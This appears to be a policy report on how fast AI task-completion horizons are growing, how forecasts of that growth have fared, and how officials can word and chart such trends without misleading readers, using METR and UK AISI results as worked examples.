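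Faisal reports a time horizon of one working week on checkable tasks from METR's November 2026 update. Reaching a working month would take just over two doublings, or about seven months at the update's doubling time of 3.6 months and 14 months at the old doubling time of seven months. At either rate, the horizon would reach a month well before 2030, but only for checkable tasks, a narrower range of work than the letter described.

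### Curves that fit the same points

An exponential is only one of the curves that could pass through METR's data. Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. The time for *n* doublings is then:

*T* = *d* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*n*−1))

Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1, faster than exponential if *r* is below 1, and slower if *r* is above 1. If *d* is seven, the first two doublings take 13, 14 and 16 months for *r* values of 0.9, 1 and 1.3. METR's interval for GPT-5 alone covers a fourfold range, or two doublings, so these curves are hard to distinguish with a couple of years of data. But the first ten doublings take 46 months, 70 months and almost 25 years.

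A faster-than-exponential curve cannot last. With *r* at 0.9, the sum never exceeds 70 months no matter how many doublings it includes, so the formula gives an infinite horizon within six years. The curve may still describe a few years of progress correctly.

An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential and then levels off:

*h* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the early growth rate, and *t*₀ is the inflection point, where growth begins to slow. The curve is then at half its ceiling, so less than one doubling remains. Long before the inflection point, the ceiling has almost no effect on the data, so early results cannot show how high it is.

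Hobbs and colleagues give historical examples of several shapes that a trend can take. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades. DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 are consistent with either a faster-than-exponential curve or a single step up to a new constant rate. The usual argument for continued acceleration is that AI will speed up AI research. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, six years of progress would happen in two. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%.

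The main argument that the trend will level off is cost. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They judge that chips, energy and data would allow such growth until about 2030, if investors keep paying. An extrapolation to 2029 is therefore easier to defend than one to 2033, even if both use the same doubling time.

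### A predicted plateau and the models that followed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. Kwa and colleagues had earlier tried an S-shaped curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

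If the inflection point had already passed by June, less than one doubling was left. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's original suite, and the fitted curve typically misses the data by only about five minutes. The curve must therefore have been at or below roughly 137 minutes in June, which implies a ceiling of no more than about five hours.

The two teams got different answers partly because they measured errors differently. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Under squared error, a 20-minute miss on a model with a horizon of nearly three hours adds 400 to the total, while predicting 0.4 minutes for a model that reached 4, a tenfold mistake, adds only 13. The fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models and very little on the years in which horizons grew from seconds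 to minutes. Ge and colleagues concede that comparing the two kinds of fit is unfair, and that they judged every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

Their second model treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from training to reason step by step, each following its own sigmoid. When several sigmoids multiply, the growth rate depends on how many are still rising. Growth can look exponential for years because a new technique takes off as an old one levels off, but it stops once the last one levels off. The model puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

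Later models are strong evidence against the single sigmoid, which has a five-hour ceiling. METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 the same month the paper appeared, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview that spring. The newer suite gives longer horizons (55% longer for GPT-5), but raising the ceiling by 55% only brings it to about eight hours.

The two-part model has done somewhat better, because it predicted no visible slowdown before July. But METR's November figures show no sign of the plateau the model forecast after July. These figures come from a new suite and reached the public partly through press reports, so they are not a clean test of the forecast.

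Ge and colleagues could reply that they predicted a plateau only if no new breakthrough came along. That condition is reasonable, but it makes their model hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any continued growth to a third technique. A fairer test would name the techniques in advance. Their broader point still holds, since they present the model as an alternative to METR's forecast and call continued exponential growth plausible, and METR's data don't rule out a plateau that starts next year.

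### How official documents present the range

Governments have mostly responded to this uncertainty by publishing several futures without choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues, whose range runs from a plateau to rapid acceleration, find little expert agreement on which path is most likely. They use four scenarios that the OECD developed. Hobbs and colleagues decline to give probabilities, but they do attach a doubling assumption to each scenario:

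| OECD scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Coding tasks in mid-2030, at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | one to two working weeks |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | four to five working months |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | many working years |

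The four-hour figure comes from the OECD. The others come from applying the OECD's assumptions to GPT-5's 137 minutes, and the last one mainly shows that the formula is no longer useful at that point. The OECD stops extrapolating at one month because it doubts that task length means much beyond that.

The date of the final scenario depends heavily on the 10% figure, which Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3%, it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037.

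The units also need checking. The OECD uses a calendar month of 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends, while METR uses a working month of about 10,000 minutes. The difference is more than two doublings, or 15 months at the seven-month rate. Hobbs and colleagues also give GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes in their text and 137 in a table. The larger number is probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.

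The "stalls" scenario's four-hour limit on the software horizon was out of date almost at once. The paper appeared on 3 February 2026 and used information up to October 2025. By May, METR's chart showed a model at four times that limit. Measured horizons have grown faster than in any of the four scenarios. This does not mean the world is in the "accelerates" scenario, which also requires AI to match people at nearly all cognitive work and to guide robots through complex tasks. Progress could still stall at today's higher level.

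The summary of the *International AI Safety Report* projects that the computing power for the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, but the main text projects about 3,000-fold. Both figures correspond to fivefold growth a year, over three years in the summary and five in the main text, so the 24-fold difference comes entirely from the number of years.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes three paths for AI capability, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, but does not assess how likely each one is. Even on the slow path, AI completes software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days.

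The document gives two very different rates for growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Its introduction cites METR for a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or one doubling every three months. An annex gives a doubling time of about seven months. Both are defensible, since they cover different periods, but the document does not reconcile them. Starting from 12 hours, task length would reach a working month in one year at the first rate and in more than two years at the second.

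A range is useful only if officials plan for all of it. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted these scenarios, it treated high AI capability as a given and kept only the three in which progress continues or takes off. This is a sensible way to find out where a health system might fail under pressure, but it would not show whether the department was about to spend money on AI that arrives late.

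### Triggers instead of dates

Officials can avoid some of this by tying action to what AI systems have been seen to do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, a US policy research organisation. They rate specific timeline predictions as a weak signal and advise governments to set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the review, under human direction and fact-checking.

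Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, if the government has already built the programmes to deliver it. Sarma and colleagues would fund research and skills continuously, regardless of forecasts.

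They also warn against automatic "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can specify beforehand. A trigger here starts a review, and officials then decide what to do. The weakness of this approach is that a government can hold the review and do nothing.

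Triggers do not remove the need for a forecast, but they make it much shorter. If a measure takes *T* months to prepare and has to be ready when horizons reach *X*, the trigger should be set at:

*X* / 2^(*T*/*d*)

Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare for month-long tasks. It should start when horizons reach about 51 hours if the doubling time *d* is seven months, or 21 hours if it is four months. A wrong guess about *d* would still make the government start too early or too late, but the official has to guess it for one year instead of five.

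A trigger also has to be measurable. In May 2026, METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a model could have reached a trigger set at several weeks without anyone noticing. METR's longer tasks reduce that problem for now.

METR's 2025 letter fits this approach better than its headline forecast suggests. METR asked the government to prepare stronger security requirements for models "above some threshold of capability" and to have NIST lead work on how developers should measure dangerous capabilities. Neither request depends on AI being able to complete month-long tasks by 2030.

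### How forecasts have done so far

Forecasters can rarely check their predictions about human-level AI, so the useful evidence of their accuracy comes from shorter-term forecasts of test scores. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran between 2021 and 2023. Forecasters predicted scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and the actual scores were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine-learning researchers had improved.

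Experts made a similar mistake in 2026. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs regular surveys on AI progress, asked its panel to predict the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The panel predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR's figure reached 3.1 hours. The forecast left room for only about 10% more growth in nearly eight months, but a time horizon that doubles every four to seven months grows that much in two to four weeks.

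The best-known error in the other direction comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. When lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised upward. At 65%, events the scenario places two years ahead would take just over three years. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his own estimate for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030.

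| Forecast | Prediction | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, from 2021 | benchmark scores | far higher than most expected | too slow |
| METR, March 2025 | 16 hours by February 2028, at seven months per doubling | at least 16 hours by May 2026 | too slow |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | the scenario's pace for 2025 | about 65% of it, later revised upward | too fast |
| Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid, February 2026 | a ceiling of about five hours | at least 16 hours by May 2026 | too slow |
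| Sarma and colleagues' fast case, 2026 | week-long projects in late 2026 or early 2027 | a working week on checkable tasks, November 2026 | about right |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours at 80% by year-end | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | too slow |

The table has too little evidence to support a general rule, such as that officials should expect faster progress than forecasters predict. Three of the six rows rest on METR's results from the same few months of 2026, so they are closer to one surprise than to three. The one forecast that was too fast was also the only one about a whole sequence of events, including effects outside the tests. The table is consistent with test scores rising faster than forecasters expect while wider changes take longer.

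Longer-range forecasts have varied so much that their exact dates deserve little weight. A 2022 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task. A similar survey a year later gave 2047. The 2023 survey also included a question about the full automation of labour, for which the median was 2116. The difference in wording therefore shifted the median by 69 years, compared with 13 years between the two surveys.

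Sarma and colleagues think it matters little in practice whether the date is 2027 or 2030, since both are much earlier than the dates experts gave five years ago. That is right for a government deciding whether to prepare at all. But for anyone drafting a law, those three years determine whether the rules arrive in time, since the EU took slightly longer than that to bring the AI Act into force after proposing it.

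## Wording and charts that officials read correctly

Officials can misread even a sound doubling time, because most people are bad at working out in their heads how large something becomes after repeated doubling. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s. In 2020, several teams tested remedies while governments were trying to explain the exponential spread of COVID-19 to the public.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

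In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index that rose about 2.7-fold a year from 1970 and asked them to estimate its value for 1979. At that rate, it would have reached about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half of that.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, restate the result as a formula. If a series grows as e^(*bx*), people continue it roughly as e^(*βbx*), with *β* typically below 0.2. They would typically extend an index that grows 172% a year as if it grew by 22% or less. Seeing more data points did not help, so adding more models to a chart may not help either. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people do much better with falling numbers.

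The 1975 experiment treats continued exponential growth as the correct answer. But someone who guesses low may doubt that the growth will last, which is often sensible. Later researchers reduced this problem by asking about the past or by telling participants the growth rate.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run in the second half of March 2020. Each had more than 500 American adults, according to the website TherapyToronto. In the first study, participants estimated the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their average answers were close to a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%.

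In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly assume steady growth and stating that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates were still too low, but they followed the real curve more closely than the control group's. Because participants read the warning and the doubling time together, the study cannot show which of them helped.

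The third study is the most useful for anyone writing a briefing. Participants read the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Half of them first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number. Both groups knew the doubling time, so stating it was not enough. An adviser should write out the steps or give the total, here five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

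Support for social distancing also rose in the second and third studies. The paper gives significance levels (*p* = 0.019 and 0.024) but not the size of the increase, so this is weaker evidence that better arithmetic changes people's views on policy.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, compared different ways of describing the same epidemic. They asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, to answer without a calculator. A country has 974 cases, and the number either "grows by 26% per day" or "doubles every 3 days", which is practically the same rate. Protective measures would slow growth to 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days. Some students estimated numbers of cases, while others estimated how long the country would take to reach a million:

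| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days without measures | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases the measures would prevent in 30 days | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to reach 1 million without measures | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days the measures would gain | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Giving students doubling times instead of growth rates helped a lot, although 67% of them still underestimated the number of cases after 30 days, compared with 90% of those given growth rates. Asking about time instead of the number of cases helped even more. The median answer was correct when the right answer was 30 days, though people might guess that anyway because it is a round number. The median was also correct when the answer was 80 days, at least for students who knew the doubling time.

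Knowing about the bias does not seem to protect people from it. In *How to better communicate exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier version of the paper, Schonger and Sele report that most of the students who estimated cases expected others to guess too low, but then guessed too low themselves.

Evaluators already report doubling times, so they have avoided the worst of these formats. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks equals growth of about 16% a month, which probably sounds much slower to most readers. A briefing can also state how long it would take to get from one level to another. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, or about 14 months.

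### Experiments on linear and logarithmic charts

Equal distances stand for equal amounts on a linear axis but equal multiples on a logarithmic one, where steady exponential growth is therefore a straight line. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Half saw a linear chart and half a logarithmic one. The team then asked which of two consecutive periods in April had the larger increase in deaths.

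Of the people shown the linear chart, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown the logarithmic one. The paper's regression results imply that about 92% and 10%, respectively, correctly answered a similar question about an invented disease. Ten per cent is far worse than guessing between two periods, so the logarithmic chart must have misled people as well as confusing them. They probably took the flattening curve to mean fewer new deaths. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

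The logarithmic group also made worse predictions. On average, it predicted 71,250 deaths by 25 April, while the linear group predicted 63,429. The actual number was 54,256. But the questions suited linear charts, which show absolute increases directly. When readers raised this under the team's summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), one of the researchers accepted that other questions or another logarithmic chart might have given a different result.

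The paper's claim that the axis also changes policy preferences is much less secure. When the groups were compared without adjustment, the difference in worry about the health crisis was borderline (*p* = 0.08), and there was no sign of a difference in support for closing businesses, wearing masks or a tax to pay for them. Differences appeared only after the team adjusted for other answers, including some that the chart may have influenced. Adjusting for answers like these can create a difference where none exists.

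Other experiments also gave conflicting results on attitudes. Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, found that people who saw logarithmic charts predicted growth less accurately, thought COVID-19 less dangerous and were less willing to support action against it. Education reduced these effects but did not remove them. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, found no difference in support for a stay-at-home policy among 2,500 Canadians who saw a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. More than half gave the policy the highest possible support, which left little room for any chart to raise it.

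Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that logarithmic charts can help people forecast exponential growth. They recruited 122 volunteers through social media and explained linear and logarithmic axes to them. The volunteers then saw the first 20 days of invented epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Their estimates were more accurate with logarithmic charts at the two slowest growth rates. At faster rates, they generally did worst with a linear chart whose axis was long enough for a much larger outbreak, because the long axis made the early growth look almost flat.

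These findings can be reconciled because the two charts suit different questions. A linear chart suits questions about when a number rose more, while a logarithmic chart suits questions about where it is heading, provided somebody explains the axis first. Romano and colleagues recommend a linear chart, or at least both, but none of their participants saw both. They considered adding a group that would, but chose to keep the two existing groups larger.

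None of these experiments used a chart of AI capabilities or tested officials. Officials may do better than the general public, since many have a degree and can ask an adviser. But an AI chart is easier to misread, because few people have come across a "50% time horizon", whereas nearly everyone knows what a death is.

### The time-horizon chart on two axes

The table below shows how high four of METR's results would be on a chart 10 cm tall, using either a linear axis from zero to 16 hours or a logarithmic axis from one minute to 16 hours.

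| Model and release date | 50% time horizon | Height on linear axis | Height on logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0.4 mm | 18 mm |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 6 mm | 60 mm |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 22 mm | 78 mm |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 75 mm | 96 mm |

On the linear chart, growth before 2025 looks almost flat. The 17-fold increase from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet takes up less than 6 mm, while the roughly threefold increase from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 takes up 53 mm. Any exponential looks like this on a linear axis, because the last doubling always fills the top half of the chart. An official could easily conclude from this chart that AI took off in late 2025. A linear chart that ended with GPT-4 would have seemed to show a take-off in 2023.

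A logarithmic chart is better for judging whether the rate has changed. On it, the points rise by about 1.8 mm a month between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 3 mm a month between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Fox shows policymakers METR's data on both linear and logarithmic axes for this reason, and points out that the acceleration in 2024 is easier to see on the logarithmic one. A slowdown would also be easier to see. If each new model added four hours to the last one's horizon, a linear chart would show steady progress, while the line on a logarithmic chart would flatten.

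A logarithmic chart hides the absolute size of a change. Going from 3 minutes to 6 takes up the same height as going from 6 hours to 12, although a government would probably care far more about the second change. Fast growth can also look unremarkable, because many people take a straight line to mean that nothing unusual is happening.

The axis also affects how uncertain the results look. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, would be about 38 cm long on the linear chart, running far off the top, but less than 4 cm long on the logarithmic chart. The effect is reversed for GPT-4, whose interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes is about half a millimetre long on the linear chart, smaller than most printed dots, and 2 cm long on the logarithmic one.

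For most briefings, a logarithmic chart with a short explanation and three or four results written out in words is probably the best compromise. The axis should have a label at each doubling (one hour, two hours, four hours) instead of at 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes. The explanation can be as short as "each line is twice the one below". Parts of this design come from several of the experiments, but none of them tested it as a whole.

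### What readers take from the chart

In February 2026, an MIT Technology Review article by Grace Huckins called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Sydney Von Arx of METR told Huckins there were "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph". The AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji questioned whether a task that takes longer is necessarily harder. METR seems to have found the criticism fair, since its *Progress Report* (2026) recommends the article as "particularly nuanced".

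The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that techno-optimists cite a chart as a sign that human-level AI is close, while some people worried about AI safety cite the same chart as a sign of coming disaster. Some chief executives have changed their companies' strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The article notes that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely an AI takeover is.

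Because time horizons are given in hours, "a 12-hour time horizon" can sound as if the model works for 12 hours. The figure refers to how long the task would take a person, and the model usually needs far less time. An official who misreads it might assume that defenders have half a day to notice an automated attack.

Other misreadings come from how people summarise the trend. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The number is right, but it describes how long a model's time horizon takes to double, not how good the model is. On METR's logistic curve with a typical steepness (*β* = 0.86), doubling a model's horizon from one hour to two raises its success rate on one-hour tasks from 50% to about 64%, a real improvement but one that few people would call twice as good.

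### The parts of a complete trend claim

AISI's explanation of one of its results is a good example of careful wording. AISI estimates that, in its own set-up and with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. It adds that this estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in its narrow cyber suite.

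This is a snapshot, so it has no time period. Most of its parts carry over to a trend claim, which also needs dates and a clear sign of whether it is a forecast:

| Part | AISI's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI's trend claim of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AISI measured | length of cyber tasks, in experts' time | the same, for the best models at each date |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
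| Test conditions | 2.5 million tokens, simple scaffold, narrow suite | the same |
| Period covered | one model | late 2024 to February 2026 |
| Uncertainty | an estimate, partly from experts' guesses at task length | 4.1 to 5.0 months if AISI leaves out any one model, and few long tasks |
| Forecast? | no | no |

The restriction to similar tasks is easy to overlook, but it limits the claim more than any of the numbers do. AISI's narrow suite consists of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, which cover only some of the skills needed for a real attack. Describing the results as being about "cyberattacks" rather than "cyber tasks in AISI's tests" would therefore be inaccurate.

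Many readers will also take "80% of the time" to mean that the model would get any given task right on four attempts out of five. On METR's tasks, models tend to either pass a given task consistently or fail it consistently. If the same is true of AISI's tasks, "about four in five such tasks" would be a better description.

In epidemiology, *Doubling time of infectious diseases* recommends that anyone who reports a doubling time at least say when the count began and how long the observation lasted. Estimates from only the latest week or two of data were very short, whatever the underlying growth rate. METR's doubling times of 89 and 196 days likewise differ only because they start from different dates, and an official who hears one without its date has no way of knowing that the other exists.

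AISI does not offer its curve as a forecast, so the past tense describes it more faithfully. "Doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026" reports test results and will stay true whatever later tests show. Changing the verb to "doubles" implies that the trend will continue, which could prove wrong as soon as AISI tests the next model.

### From one result to a briefing

Suppose an adviser in May 2026 has a one-line note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete 16-minute cyber tasks. A minister may well find that reassuring. But the model came out in September 2025, and at AISI's estimated rate the best models' horizon would have roughly tripled since then. Using the figures AISI published that month, the adviser could write this instead:

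> In AISI's tests, the cyber tasks that the best AI models could complete doubled in length about every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, roughly a ninefold increase in 15 months. Length is the time a task takes a human expert, and the models had to succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 16 minutes. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend, and AISI cannot yet tell whether progress has sped up. AISI used self-contained exercises, which do not show how models would perform against defended systems. It also limited how much text the models could process, so they could probably do more with a higher limit. The doubling time is uncertain and is not a forecast. AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025, and leaving out any one model moves the current estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

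The adviser calculated the ninefold figure (15 months is about 3.2 doublings) and included it because participants in Lammers and colleagues' third study underestimated growth even when they knew the doubling time.

The paragraph has about 160 words, which is too long for a speech or the first line of a submission. The adviser can shorten it by cutting any qualifier whose absence wouldn't mislead a reader.

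The adviser can leave out the token limit. "In AISI's tests" already makes clear that there were test conditions, and the limit makes the models look weaker than they are, so the shorter claim errs toward understating what they can do. A team planning for well-funded attackers should keep the limit in. The adviser can also leave out the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months if they round 4.7 to "about five", which doesn't suggest much precision.

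A writer can also cut the 80% success rate, but only along with the 16-minute example. A level such as 16 minutes means little without its success rate, but the doubling time is about the same at 50% and 80%.

What remains fits into one sentence:

> In AISI's tests, the cyber tasks that the best AI models could complete doubled in length, measured by the time human experts need, about every five months between late 2024 and early 2026.

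Any further cut would change the sentence's meaning. Without "in AISI's tests", it is about real-world attacks. Without "cyber", it is about AI in general, and without "experts' time", readers may think of how long the model runs. Without the dates, it becomes a forecast. "AI hacking ability doubles every five months" is much easier to remember, but it keeps only the restriction to cyber.

The one-sentence version still omits that the two newest models had beaten the trend, so an official who plans around five months might prepare too slowly. If there is room for a second sentence, it should mention those two models.

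Officials who have to plan ahead also need a conditional statement, preferably in the time format that worked best in Schonger and Sele's study. A report could say, "If the recent rate continued, going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks would take about 14 months; at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, it would take two years." The two durations show the uncertainty in a form that officials can use directly in a timetable.

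### Whether careful wording survives

One objection is that nobody will repeat a 31-word sentence with dates in it. "Twice as good every seven months" reached a radio audience without its qualifiers. METR's staff told MIT Technology Review that they doubted caveats would survive the hype, however carefully METR wrote them. METR has dropped some itself. Its 2025 letter to the US government left out the restriction to software tasks. If an adviser insists on the full version, the minister may use someone else's shorter one.

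People tend to underestimate exponential growth, but that error cancels out an overstatement only by luck. A third of Schonger and Sele's students who had the doubling time did not underestimate the number of cases, and an official with a spreadsheet will not either. An exaggerated claim will leave these readers with too high an estimate.

The objection is right about caveats that come after the claim, since anyone who quotes the claim can leave them out. It is weaker against qualifiers inside the claim, such as "cyber tasks" or "doubled", because removing them means rewriting the sentence. That is a reason to expect them to survive longer, but the pandemic experiments provide no evidence for this. They tested what people understood from a chart or text in front of them and did not follow a claim as it passed from person to person.

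When a claim has to be very short, it is safer to drop the number along with the qualifiers. AISI does this when it sums up its results as doubling "on the order of months, not years". That is true whether the doubling time is 4.7 months or 8, with or without the newest models, and for both METR's software tasks and AISI's cyber tasks. The phrase is short enough for a speech, and a minister can conclude from it that last year's assessment needs replacing. It is too imprecise for deciding how much to budget or when a rule should take effect, but the officials working on those questions have time to read the whole paragraph.

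## How trend claims have reached ministers and legislators

In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to British business leaders dated 15 April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that on AISI's assessment "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. Liz Kendall was the technology secretary, whose department includes AISI, and Dan Jarvis was the security minister. Enough documents are public to trace the claim from AISI's tests to the letter and beyond, and to see what was left out.

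### One claim in six versions

The wording of the eight-month doubling claim varied before any minister signed it. In December 2025, the summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said performance was doubling every eight months "in some areas". The UK Government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was more exact, applying the figure only to the duration of "some cyber tasks" that AI systems can complete without human direction.

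The day after the ministers' letter, techUK, a trade body for technology companies, repeated their claim almost word for word in a news item, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). AISI explained its estimate to the public in May.

| Date | Document | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trends Report, summary | "performance in some areas" | 8 months |
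| December 2025 | Government press release | duration of some cyber tasks that AI completes alone | about 8 months |
| February 2026 | AISI's internal estimate | length of cyber tasks, at 80% success | 4.7 months |
| 15 April 2026 | Ministers' letter | "frontier model capabilities" | 4 months |
| 16 April 2026 | techUK's news item | "frontier model capabilities" | 4 months |
| May 2026 | AISI's public explanation | length of cyber tasks in its narrow suite, at 80% success and with 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months, with two newer models above the trend |

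The ministers' most serious omission was not saying what had doubled. AISI had measured the length of tasks by how long they take a human expert. A company director who reads only that "capabilities" are doubling could think that successful attacks, or the damage they cause, double every four months, but AISI had measured neither. Kendall and Jarvis also left out the cyber suite, the success rate, the token limit and the period the estimate covered.

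The context makes up for some of this. The whole letter is about cyber security, and the sentence before this one mentions "AI cyber capabilities", so few readers will have thought the ministers meant AI's ability to translate or diagnose disease. Leaving out the token limit also did little harm, since the limit makes models look weaker than they are.

The word "previously" is harder to defend. Eight months was AISI's estimate in November 2025, and its estimate of 4.7 months, made three months later, covers the whole period since late 2024. Both estimates include models released in 2025, so the periods they cover overlap, and at least part of the change was a revision to AISI's estimate of the same progress. Most readers will instead take "previously" to mean that AI used to double its capabilities every eight months and then sped up. AISI partly invited this reading by calling the newer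 figure "an acceleration" from the older one.

Kendall and Jarvis also used the rate as a forecast. They called the trajectory "clear" and told businesses to plan for capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year. The direction was clear enough, but AISI wrote in May that its evidence did not show how the pace of progress would evolve. Planning for fast growth is still reasonable advice, because a company loses little if it prepares for growth that doesn't come.

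### Where the "4" may have come from

AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months rounds to five, not four. Its May explanation contains several numbers closer to four, but AISI does not connect any of them with the letter.

When AISI left out one model at a time, the fastest result was 4.1 months. The ministers' figure may have come from the bottom of that range, although that would be an odd choice for a headline figure. AISI's fit to METR's software tasks gave 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. If the ministers' figure came from that fit, it described software tasks, not cyber tasks. The version with Mythos Preview is an unlikely source, because METR did not add that model to its chart until May.

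AISI may also have made a new cyber estimate in April. It had just tested Mythos Preview, which was far above the 4.7-month curve, so including it would have shortened the doubling time. This is perhaps the most likely explanation, because Kendall and Jarvis mention that test in the sentence before their figure. But AISI's May post gives no cyber doubling time that includes Mythos Preview. Another possibility is that someone dropped the decimal from 4.7.

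The difference hardly matters to the letter's readers, because a company board would do the same things whether task length grows eightfold or only sixfold in a year.

The bigger problem is that nobody outside government could check the figure for several weeks. techUK credited it to AISI's "latest report", but the February estimate was internal, and the Trends Report gave eight months. AISI could have avoided this by publishing a one-page note on the day of the letter, with the quantity, the success rate and the dates.

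### A faster rate and the same advice

Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to take "the same cyber hygiene measures" against AI-driven threats as against traditional ones. They advised boards to discuss cyber risk and use the government's code of practice on governing it. They also advised companies to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers basics such as updating software and keeping backups, and to follow the NCSC's advice and sign up to its free service that warns organisations of potential attacks.

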